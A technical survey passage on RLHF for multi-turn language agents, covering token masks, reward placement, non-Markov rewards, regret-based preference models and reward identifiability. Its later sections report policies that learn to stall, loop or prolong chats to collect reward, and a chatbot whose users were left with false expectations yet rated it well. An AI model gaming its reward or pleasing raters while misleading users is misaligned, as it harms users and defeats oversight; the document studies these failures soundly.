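A language model can compute a probability for any text, including a web page that it has just retrieved. Training code will therefore treat the page as the policy's own writing unless something prevents it. The usual safeguard is a mask $m_j$, which equals 1 for tokens that the policy wrote and 0 for all others. With the mask, the drift penalty for an episode is

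$$\beta \sum_j m_j \big[\log \pi(y_j \mid y_{<j}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid y_{<j})\big]$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the transcript and $y_{<j}$ is everything before it. The environment's true probabilities cancel in a comparison of two policies, but the two models' *predictions* of the environment's text do not. If they differ by only 0.01 per token, in the same direction, over a 500-token document, the unmasked penalty changes by $5\beta$. The policy would pay as much for that as for writing a response that had become almost 150 times more likely.

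Developers of search agents apply the same mask to the rest of the training loss, so that a reward for a good answer doesn't also train the model to reproduce the retrieved documents. *R1-Searcher* (2025) uses this mask, and *Search-R1* (2025) reports that masking made training more stable and consistently improved results. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a small Llama model averaged 36.1 over seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 34.5 without it. It scored higher with the mask on five datasets and the same on the other two.

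The mask works only if the training code has an exact record of which tokens the policy wrote. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agent-R1* that some systems save an episode as text and split it into tokens again for training, which may not reproduce the original tokens. For example, a word that the policy produced as two tokens may become one. This can shift the boundaries of the mask and distort the probabilities, so Cheng and colleagues store the original tokens of every turn.

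Randomness in the environment's replies causes a different problem for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reverses the formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty and recovers the score from the ratio of that policy's probabilities to the reference model's. For an episode of $T$ turns, Xiong and colleagues derive

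$$R(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\star(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] \Big)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the score of the whole episode and $V$ is the best achievable value after subtracting the drift penalty. The term $V(s_1)$ is the same for two episodes with the same prompt, so it cancels when someone compares them. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the environment's replies turned out than the policy could expect. If a user's answer is equally likely to leave the conversation with a value of 0.8 or 0.4, the expected value is 0.6 and the luck is +0.2 or −0.2.

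A code interpreter gives the same output for the same code, so the luck term is zero and training can ignore it. Xiong and colleagues ignored it and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 77.5% to 83.9% on a standard set of school maths problems. With a human user, ignoring the term credits the policy for chance variation in the user's replies, and training no longer leads to the best policy. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the values and correcting for the luck term, but they leave this to future work.

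### Where the reward goes

A reward model that scores a complete response produces one number, but the token-level description needs a reward for every token. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to add the whole score at the end marker and subtract the drift penalty at every token. They call this a contradiction because the reward model treats the whole response as one action, while the training algorithm treats each token as an action.

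Ren and colleagues extend the rule to whole episodes by placing the reward on the last token that the policy writes, which is action 11 in the Oslo example. If the user sends the last message, perhaps to say that the answer was wrong, the reward still goes on the policy's last token, because the policy takes no later action. A reward for a single turn goes on that turn's end marker, although the training code may have to wait for the environment's reply before computing it. Other methods spread the reward over earlier turns or tokens.

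### Four inputs for a learned reward

A learned reward also needs a definition of what it reads. The main options are these:

| Input | Form | A judgement it can express |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | $r(s_t, a_t)$ | The reply is polite |
| State, action and next state | $r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The command ran without an error |
| History and action | $r(h_t, a_t)$ | The agent has asked this before |
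| Whole trajectory | $R(\tau)$ | The lesson was well paced |

The history $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. If the state is the full transcript, the state-action and history-action forms are identical. They differ when the state leaves something out, for example when a reward model receives only the latest exchange.

Adding the next state to the reward function's inputs matters more for judging episodes than for training on a known reward. Suppose a command succeeds half the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Replacing this reward with its average, 0.5, leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. But two episodes that end with this command and differ only in whether it succeeded would then receive equal scores, although a person comparing them would prefer the success.

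Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use two of these inputs for coding agents. An agent that calls the same tool repeatedly may still pass the final tests, so a reward based only on the tests doesn't discourage the repetition. They therefore had a language model judge several possible continuations of the same episode against written criteria, one of which penalised unproductive loops. In one version, the judge saw the history and each proposed action but not its result, because running every candidate would have required many parallel copies of the environment. In the other, it compared stretches of several turns, including their results. Training on episodes that the judge selected and that also passed the tests led to higher accuracy than training on episodes selected by the tests alone.

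### When the current step is not enough

Take the rule "do not ask the same question twice". A support assistant has two turns, and in each it can ask for the order number ($A$) or the delivery address ($B$). Asking for both is good in either order, and asking for the same thing twice is bad. Suppose the reward model sees only the turn number and the current question, so that it gives $r_1(A)$ or $r_1(B)$ in the first turn and $r_2(A)$ or $r_2(B)$ in the second. Whatever these four numbers are,

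$$\underbrace{[r_1(A) + r_2(B)]}_{\text{good}} + \underbrace{[r_1(B) + r_2(A)]}_{\text{good}} = \underbrace{[r_1(A) + r_2(A)]}_{\text{bad}} + \underbrace{[r_1(B) + r_2(B)]}_{\text{bad}}$$

If both good episodes had higher returns than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward of this form can express the rule, however much data people provide. Showing the reward model the user's latest message helps a little, because an order number in that message reveals the previous question. But the model still can't detect a repetition three turns later.

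*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with the same structure in a proof. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. The paper considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state gives only the current position.

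They also found that such tasks are not rare. In small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether each set had a suitable reward. In almost every setting they tried, some sets had none, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The rule about questions also has dissimilar acceptable policies, because it accepts two quite different orders and rejects mixtures of them. When a suitable reward exists, an efficient algorithm can find it, but only if the designer knows the environment exactly. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which matters for a reward model meant to cover many users and tools.

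*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. A conversation is risk-sensitive in this sense if a second mistake is far worse than the first, so the right penalty depends on what has already gone wrong.

These results depend on what the state contains. If the state includes the full transcript, the reward for the current step can depend on whether the question is new.

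### Giving the reward a memory

The most direct fix is to include the history in the state. This is easy with language models, because attention gives them access to any earlier part of their input. The history also helps when the policy cannot observe part of the environment, such as the files on a server or what a user really wants. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent episodes this way: a hidden state produces observations, and the policy acts on the full history of observations and actions, which contains all the information available to the policy about what will come next.

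When the state is the full history, almost no state occurs twice. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations per turn, there are $10^{20}$ different histories of ten turns. A reward model therefore has to generalise from similar histories. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

Transcripts can also grow too long for a model to use effectively, so some agents work from a shortened version. In Cheng and colleagues' framework, the environment builds the next context by a rule that can append, select or summarise earlier turns. If the summary leaves out a question the agent asked in turn 2, a reward model that reads only the summary can't penalise the agent for repeating it in turn 9. If the reward model reads the full transcript but the policy reads only the summary, the policy receives a penalty it can't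 predict.

A designer who knows what matters can add just that to the state, for example a list of the questions asked so far. When nobody knows in advance, the reward model can learn what to remember. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give it a memory $u_t$ that changes with every step:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, u_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta(u_t, s_t, a_t)$$

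The function $\delta$ updates the memory and is learned together with the reward. Early and colleagues trained on total scores for whole trajectories instead of comparisons. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They preferred it to attention-based models because it carries an explicit memory forward.

In one of their five tasks, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has first collected a key, but the state contains only its position. A model without memory predicted the total scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best LSTM design overall. Another LSTM, which read the whole trajectory and produced only a total, had a slightly lower error of 0.36. But when the researchers derived step rewards from it by comparing its predictions before and after each step, the average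 error was about as large as for the model without memory. Reward models for robots were also more accurate on whole attempts than on single steps.

The policy needs the memory too. An agent that received the *true* reward but saw only its position did badly, because it couldn't tell whether it already had the key. Early and colleagues therefore added the learned memory to the agent's state. The agent then performed nearly as well as agents with access to the true hidden information, and better than them in two tasks.

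The tasks were small, and a program generated the labels. In most tests, researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best LSTM became as inaccurate as a memoryless model with perfect labels, but random swaps only crudely imitate human error. The labels also came from a process with a simple memory, and human raters may not judge that way.

### Hidden reward states

The memory can describe the person giving the feedback rather than the task, such as a reader who grows impatient or loses confidence that an argument is making progress. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) builds a general theory around such hidden states. At step $t$ the person is in an internal state $u_t$, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier internal states. The reward is $r_t(s_t,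 u_t, a_t)$. The policy receives neither $u_t$ nor the reward, only feedback that depends on the reward.

The framework covers cardinal feedback, which rates one trajectory (for instance, as satisfactory or not), and dueling feedback, which compares two. In dueling feedback, the probability of preferring one trajectory depends on the difference between their rewards. Either type can be given once at the end or at several points during the trajectory, so ordinary RLHF, ratings of single reasoning steps and comparisons of short segments are all special cases.

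The guarantees require stronger assumptions than the definition. The visible history must determine the internal state, although the learner doesn't know how. The true reward function must belong to a class that the learner specifies in advance. The next visible state may depend only on the current visible state and action. If the state is just the latest message, an impatient user who starts writing shorter messages violates this last condition, but including the whole transcript in the state can restore it. The general definition covers a user who arrives in a bad mood for reasons that never appear in the text, but the guarantees do not.

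Under these assumptions, Kausik and colleagues bound the total shortfall over $N$ episodes, meaning how much reward the learner loses compared with always using the best policy. For cardinal feedback, one of their algorithms has a shortfall of at most about

$$\Big( p\,|S|\sqrt{T|A|} + \sum_{t} \sqrt{d_t\, c_t} \Big) \sqrt{N}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the horizon and $p$ is the number of steps with feedback, over which the sum runs. The quantities $d_t$ and $c_t$ measure how complex the class of possible reward functions is at step $t$. The first term is the cost of learning how the environment behaves and the second is the cost of learning the reward. Because the total grows with $\sqrt{N}$, four times as many episodes halve the average shortfall.

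The bound improves on treating the whole history as the state, which would make the first term grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The second term can still be enormous if the reward may depend on the history in arbitrary ways. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that clicks when all the digits so far are correct. With six digits and ten options for each, someone who hears every click clearly needs at most 60 attempts, while someone who learns only whether the lock opened may need a million. The algorithm behind the bound learns the reward separately for each step, so it doesn't take advantage of the clicks. A second algorithm does so by linking its estimates from one step to the next. When feedback comes only at the end, no algorithm can avoid needing exponentially many attempts.

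Treating a pair of trajectories as one large episode, with the difference in reward as its score, works badly for comparisons. The way to maximise the difference is to pair a good policy with a terrible one, and users would see the results of both. Kausik and colleagues prove that this approach never stops incurring losses. They instead consider only policies that could still turn out to be the best, and compare the two whose difference is most uncertain. The shortfall then has the same form as for ratings.

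Kausik and colleagues ran no experiments, and their algorithms search over all models consistent with the data, which isn't feasible for a large language model. The number of possible transcripts also makes $|S|$ astronomically large for conversations. An extension replaces $|S|$ with a measure of how complex the environment's behaviour is, but nobody knows how large that measure is for human users.

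## What people express when they prefer one trajectory

Developers who fit a reward model to comparisons have to assume something about why people choose one segment over another. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to choose the segment whose rewards add up to more. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people judge how good the decisions were. The same answers can produce different reward models under these two assumptions, especially if the segments stop before the outcome is known.

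### Partial return and regret

Suppose a segment $\xi$ starts in state $s_0$, contains $k$ actions and ends in state $s_k$. If people judge by partial return, the probability that they prefer the first of two segments is, as before, $\sigma\big(\sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t\big)$. If they judge by regret, they tend to prefer the segment with less of it:

$$P(\xi^1 \succ \xi^2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi^2) - \text{regret}(\xi^1)\big)$$

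Regret is the return that a segment's decisions gave up compared with the best possible decisions. It is easiest to derive when every action has a certain result and there is no discounting. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under the best policy. Before step $t$, the best achievable return is $V^*(s_t)$. After the step, it is the reward just received plus $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The regret of the step is the difference, and over two steps the value of the middle state cancels:

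$$\big[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\big] = V^*(s_0) - \big(r_0 + r_1 + V^*(s_2)\big)$$

The same cancellation happens in longer segments, so

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

Regret is therefore the start value minus the sum of the partial return and the end value. If two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the episode, their start values are equal and their end values are zero. The two formulas then give the same probability, so in a deterministic environment only incomplete segments or segments with different starts can show which formula better describes people's preferences.

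### Where the two accounts disagree

Knox and colleagues first argue from examples. In one, an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in one segment and two steps away from it in the other. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so people who judged by partial return would have no preference.

In the other example, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second clip, a car starts in danger of crashing but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash. The table assumes that the goal is five steps away at the start, that the penalty for a scrape is 5, and that the penalty for a crash is 100.

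| Segment | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

With these numbers, the regret formula gives a 98% chance that someone prefers the steps towards the goal, and near certainty that they prefer the car that escapes. Most readers will probably agree with both choices.

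Chance makes the matter less clear. Suppose a lottery ticket costs \$2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying \$1,000, so that buying it loses \$1 on average. If the ticket wins, buying it has a partial return of 998, and a judge who goes by partial return will prefer it to keeping the \$2. The deterministic formula for regret has the same problem, since it gives the winning purchase a regret of −998. Knox and colleagues therefore remove the effect of luck at each step, which leaves

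$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $A^*$ is the optimal advantage. Buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses.

It is less obvious that people judge this way. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The deterministic formula better fits people who judge outcomes but also look ahead, because it includes both luck and the value of the final state. The same choice arises in conversations when an assistant guesses what a vague request means and happens to be right. A rater can reward the good result or penalise the assistant for guessing.

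### The delivery study

To find out which formula fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gets a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Squares with a coin add 1, and those with a roadblock subtract 1.

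The researchers explained these rewards as amounts of money and had the subjects drive the van themselves. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

They computed partial return and regret from the true reward function, fitted one scaling factor for each formula, and measured how well each formula predicted held-out answers. The last column shows the loss converted to a probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the formula gave to the subjects' actual answers.

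| Prediction based on | Mean test loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither formula predicted them well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because subjects could also answer "same", and each such answer adds at least 0.69 under any formula.

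A second analysis doesn't depend on the exact form of either formula. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects more often chose the clip in which the van's situation had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. People evidently considered where the van started and ended.

The choice of formula also affected the trained policies. With training sets of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually still gave a slightly higher return. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the partial return formula, and without that part, the policies based on partial return drove worse than a policy that moved at random.

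The study's main limitation is that it used one small task whose true reward the subjects had learned. In a real application the reward is unknown, and raters of a conversation can't look up the penalty for a bad answer. Every move in the delivery task was also deterministic, so the data can't show whether people allow for luck when they compare trajectories. Although the subjects clearly looked ahead, another forward-looking measure might fit their choices as well as regret does.

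The regret formula also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately made this hard by using a task where bad driving was easy to spot but the best route from most squares was not obvious. Regret still fitted better, which suggests that a rough sense of good and bad moves is enough on a small map. It is much harder to tell whether the third message of a long negotiation was the best one available.

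### Reading a chat model's reward as an optimal advantage

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what happens when people judge by regret but developers fit the reward model as if they judged by partial return. The developers fit a function of single steps whose sum over each segment best explains the choices. That function is the reward if people judge by partial return, but the optimal advantage if they judge by regret, because negated regret is the sum of optimal advantages. In the second case, the developers would be using an advantage as a reward without knowing it.

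This turns out to be mostly harmless if the fit is exact. In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and all worse actions have negative ones. When the advantage serves as the reward, the highest possible return from any state is therefore 0, which the policy gets by always choosing the best action. The value of acting optimally later is always 0, so the discount factor multiplies nothing:

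$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The best action is the same for every discount factor, including 0.

Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow trained each reply as a separate bandit problem, although people use these assistants for whole conversations. If the reward model's score is a reward, this amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$ and ignoring a reply's effects on later turns. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes those effects, which could explain why the practice works.

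In the support assistant example from the first section, a policy trained on the true reward with $\gamma = 0$ learns to answer a vague complaint immediately, because asking a question first earns no reward in that turn. A policy trained on the optimal advantages, which were 0 for asking and −0.3 for answering, learns to ask, even though it also considers only one turn at a time.

Because the training code is the same under both readings, the success of chat models can't show that their raters judged by regret. The 2023 paper does show that developers could have obtained good multi-turn behaviour this way if their raters judged by regret.

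Knox and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, using simulated preferences based on regret. A standard learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward, because the fitted advantage showed at every step which action was best. But a fitted advantage is never exact, and its largest value in a state may not be 0. With $\gamma = 0$ this does no harm, since only the ranking of actions within a state matters. With a higher discount factor, the errors accumulate over the steps and can bias the policy towards or against ending the episode. A score that works for training one reply at a time may therefore cause problems when it is summed over twenty turns.

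An optimal advantage is also specific to one environment. Asking a question is worth less with users who leave after the first message, even if they want the same thing as everyone else. A reward for solving the problem would stay the same, and the policy could learn when to ask. This is one reason to want a true reward function, but learning one from regret-based choices is difficult. The known method has to re-estimate the optimal advantages whenever the reward model changes during training, and estimating them for something as complex as a chat model is itself a research problem.

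### What raters would have to foresee

This argument for turn-by-turn training holds only if a rater comparing two replies thinks about how the conversation would continue after each. The rater must also predict the user's behavior correctly and assume that the assistant will make the best of every later turn. It is doubtful that raters meet these conditions. The policy must also be trained to produce the highest-scoring reply, which is only approximately possible with a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

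A rater may not look ahead. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is common, because raters usually see only the conversation so far and a choice of next replies. A complete answer that assumes one meaning of the request may then look better than a clarifying question. If raters don't look ahead, their scores measure immediate appeal, and training with $\gamma = 0$ ignores the later benefit of asking.

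Zhang and colleagues labelled a question by simulating the user's reply and checking whether the model's next answer was the one that user wanted. Training on these labels raised the answers' F1, which combines precision and completeness, by 4 to 5 percentage points over training on labels based only on the earlier context. Raters who could perfectly predict the next turns would have gained nothing from seeing them. But the raters here were simulated too, so the result shows that later turns contain useful information, not how much of it people already anticipate.

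Raters may also judge a clip by mistaken expectations about what happens next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A system that models the layout correctly and treats the person as knowing it too will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

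A conversation with a chatbot can leave people with false expectations. In a shopping experiment in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people choose products with help from one of two chatbots. The first had learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation. On a scale from 1 to 5, its users rated it 3.74 before they knew whether their purchase met their requirements, and 2.65 afterwards. The second had learned from ratings given after simulated outcomes, and its users' ratings hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The first chatbot's users made worse choices but were no less satisfied at first, because much of what they knew about the products came from the chatbot.

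The third way to go wrong is to imagine an assistant that is better than the real one. Suppose that the support assistant makes poor use of the replies to its questions, and solves only 40% of problems after asking but half of them when it answers at once. A rater who imagines the best possible continuation will still prefer the question, although this assistant does better by answering at once. *SP3O* (2026) instead assumes that people understand how the policy they are watching will continue, which they may be able to pick up from the segments themselves. It doesn't require them to know optimal behaviour.

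Marklund and Van Roy drop the requirement that people's expectations be correct. They model choices by the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the judge's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\sum_t r_t + V(s_k)$$

The system learns the reward $r$ and the estimate $V$ together, then discards $V$. $V$ can therefore capture people's mistaken beliefs about the future without distorting the reward. If people don't look ahead, $V$ is zero and the formula reduces to partial return.

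The test used a 5-by-5 grid and two simulated judges with the same goal, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancelled.

This seems hard to apply to conversations. If the state is the whole transcript, two different conversations never end in the same state. The end state also contains everything that happened in the segment, so $V$ alone could explain every choice, with the reward at zero. Separating goals from beliefs would need further assumptions, for example that the reward depends only on whether the user's problem is solved.

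### Tests with language models

The most direct test would repeat the delivery study with conversations. People would compare excerpts, and researchers would check whether partial return or regret better predicts their choices. Nobody appears to have done this. It would require a known reward and a way to calculate the best continuation, both of which are hard to obtain in open-ended dialogue.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how much value an assistant loses over a whole dialogue compared with a reference planner, for example by answering too early or asking redundant questions. Calculating this loss, or regret, requires a planner with a fixed list of possible user intentions, a model of users' replies and a penalty for each turn. The result applies only within that simplified world, and the benchmark evaluates assistants, not the people who judge them.

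*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts regret into the training objective. Its method, RePO, is related to direct preference optimisation (DPO). RePO scores each step of a response by comparing the best achievable value with the value expected under the policy that wrote the response. This comparison resembles the assumption in *SP3O*.

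With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RePO won 36.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses that adjusts for length. DPO won 23.9%, and KTO, a method based on the idea that people feel losses more strongly than gains, won 34.7%. RePO's advantage over KTO was small and inconsistent, and KTO did better on another chat test, Arena-Hard, with both model sizes.

Kim and colleagues say people tend to rate an unfinished solution below a finished one, and they also tested whether their method already has this tendency. They cut off the ends of correct maths solutions and added pairs in which the complete version was preferred. On school maths problems, these pairs raised the smaller model's score by about five points under DPO and hardly changed it under RePO.

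These results support RePO as a training method but provide little evidence about how people judge. The chat comparisons came from a synthetic dataset, and the maths preferences were assigned automatically, with correct solutions ranked above incorrect ones. The responses were also single replies, so no user or tool reacted to them partway through. If a regret-based objective does well on labels that no person produced, something other than matching human judgement must explain its success.

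### Changing how people judge

Developers can also try to make people's judgements fit the formula. Christiano and colleagues did this informally when they told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, which pushes people towards judging by partial return. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied such interventions systematically in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again using the delivery task.

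In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling subjects to use the number. Calculating these numbers requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment shows only how far people's preferences can be influenced. In the second, the researchers taught subjects to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it. In a variant, subjects learned this in the van game and then judged clips from a game about a spaceship. The last experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

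| Intervention | People per group | Choices moved towards partial return | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Subjects may have failed to carry regret over to a new game because it takes more effort to calculate. Those who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained subjects in the spaceship game already followed regret more closely than the specially trained subjects followed partial return. That result supports the 2022 finding in a second game, although each group had only ten people.

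In the delivery task, people trained to judge by partial return did so more consistently than untrained subjects, but the rewards fitted to their choices led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to information that partial return leaves out even when people follow it perfectly.

The researchers also added chance to the task, with tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. This separates good decisions from good luck, which the original delivery study couldn't do. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up, luck included. The question did not shift choices significantly in that direction, but it did shift them significantly towards regret, which leaves luck out. Small changes in wording can thus affect what people report in ways the question's designers don't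 expect.

For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement. People who judge by outcome can report that winning the lottery is better than losing, and people who judge by decision can report that buying the ticket was a mistake. Raters comparing two conversations could likewise say which one turned out better for the user and, separately, in which one the assistant made better choices. The two answers would differ when an assistant guessed what a request meant and happened to be right.

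## What trajectory comparisons leave undetermined

Different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. Developers may therefore be unable to identify the right one, even if raters follow one preference formula exactly and compare every possible pair of segments many times. This is harmless when the functions lead to the same behaviour, but sometimes a policy learns to finish a task under one and to stall under another.

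Knox and colleagues define the problem precisely in their 2022 paper. They suppose that raters who follow a given preference model judge every pair of segments of a fixed length infinitely often. Many combinations of a reward function and a discount factor may still fit these judgments perfectly. The preference model is *identifiable* if all of these combinations have the same optimal policies as the true one, in every environment and for every segment length. The rewards needn't match exactly, since doubling every reward, for example, never changes which policy is best.

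If people rank trajectory segments by regret, their rankings provably determine which actions are optimal in each state, because a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The usual assumption is that people rank segments by partial return, but those rankings do not always determine the optimal actions.

### A constant that cancels

Suppose two reward functions differ by a constant $c$ at every step. Over a segment of $k$ steps, their partial returns differ by $ck$. If both segments in a comparison have $k$ steps, this amount cancels:

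$$\Big(\sum_t r^1_t + ck\Big) - \Big(\sum_t r^2_t + ck\Big) = \sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t$$

Adding a constant to each turn's reward does no harm if every episode has the same length, because all returns change by the same amount. It matters when the policy can influence when an episode ends. For example, if solving a user's problem earns a reward of 1, an additional reward of −0.1 per turn favors solving it in fewer turns, while +0.1 per turn favors prolonging the conversation.

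| Reward per turn | Return if solved in 5 turns | Return if solved in 10 turns | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | To hurry |
| +0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | To stall |

Comparing segments of equal length can never distinguish these two reward functions, but comparing the two complete episodes can. A rater who judges by partial return prefers the shorter episode 62% of the time with the negative reward per turn and 38% with the positive one.

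This problem explains why the partial return formula did so badly on the first round of data from the delivery study. Both clips in a pair always had the same number of steps before any ending, so fitting the formula to these pairs could not reveal that each move costs money. To address this, Knox and colleagues added pairs in which only one clip reached an ending, and pairs in which the two clips ended at different times. They chose these pairs by intuition and worked out the theory later.

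Chat data leave even more open, because every prompt has its own undetermined constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that the Bradley-Terry model fixes scores up to one shared constant only among items connected by a chain of comparisons. If people compare poems only with other poems, their answers can't show how a poem's score relates to the score of anything else.

These constants matter in a conversation because the policy influences which prompts it receives. If a reward model scores all replies to angry users one point higher, a policy trained to maximize the sum of the scores gains a point for every turn the user stays angry. More comparisons between replies to the same angry message wouldn't correct this, because they don't determine the offset that the network adds to all of those replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that preference data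 identify rewards only partially, and only where the comparisons provide coverage.

### Policies that stall or quit

Researchers found the same bias in adversarial imitation learning, where a network $D$ estimates the probability that a step came from an expert rather than from the policy, and the policy earns reward for steps that resemble the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that one common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, while another, $\log D$, is never positive.

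In one example, an expert walks from one place to a second and then to the goal. The reward is about 0.30 for the first step, about 0.48 for the last, and zero for walking back. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.77. Walking back once and repeating the route has a return of 1.06, so the policy learns to loop. If the reward formula is instead never positive, every step lowers the return, and the policy learns to end the episode early even in tasks where the aim is to keep going.

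Knox and colleagues tested for this bias in their 2023 paper, again with step scores fitted to simulated choices based on regret. One policy took the highest-scoring action in each state, so adding a constant to every score could not change it. The other maximised the undiscounted sum of scores over the episode.

Their prediction depended on loops, which are stretches of behaviour that begin and end in the same state. If the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, the summing policy can gain without limit by repeating it, so it never finishes. If the scores around every loop add up to less than zero, the policy will finish, even when continuing would be better. Summing should therefore do worse when this bias conflicts with the best policy, and no worse when it agrees.

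Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on 90 small grid worlds. The two policies performed differently in 75 tests, and the difference went in the predicted direction in 73 of those. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal. These results strongly support the explanation, although the bias changed performance in only 7% of tests. They could not explain what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a developer can't easily predict the direction of a new reward model's bias.

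Each turn lengthens the transcript, so it never returns to an earlier state, but it can contain nearly identical exchanges. For example, a user says thanks, the assistant offers more help, and the user says thanks again. If each round scores slightly above zero, a policy trained to maximize the summed score is rewarded for prolonging the exchange.

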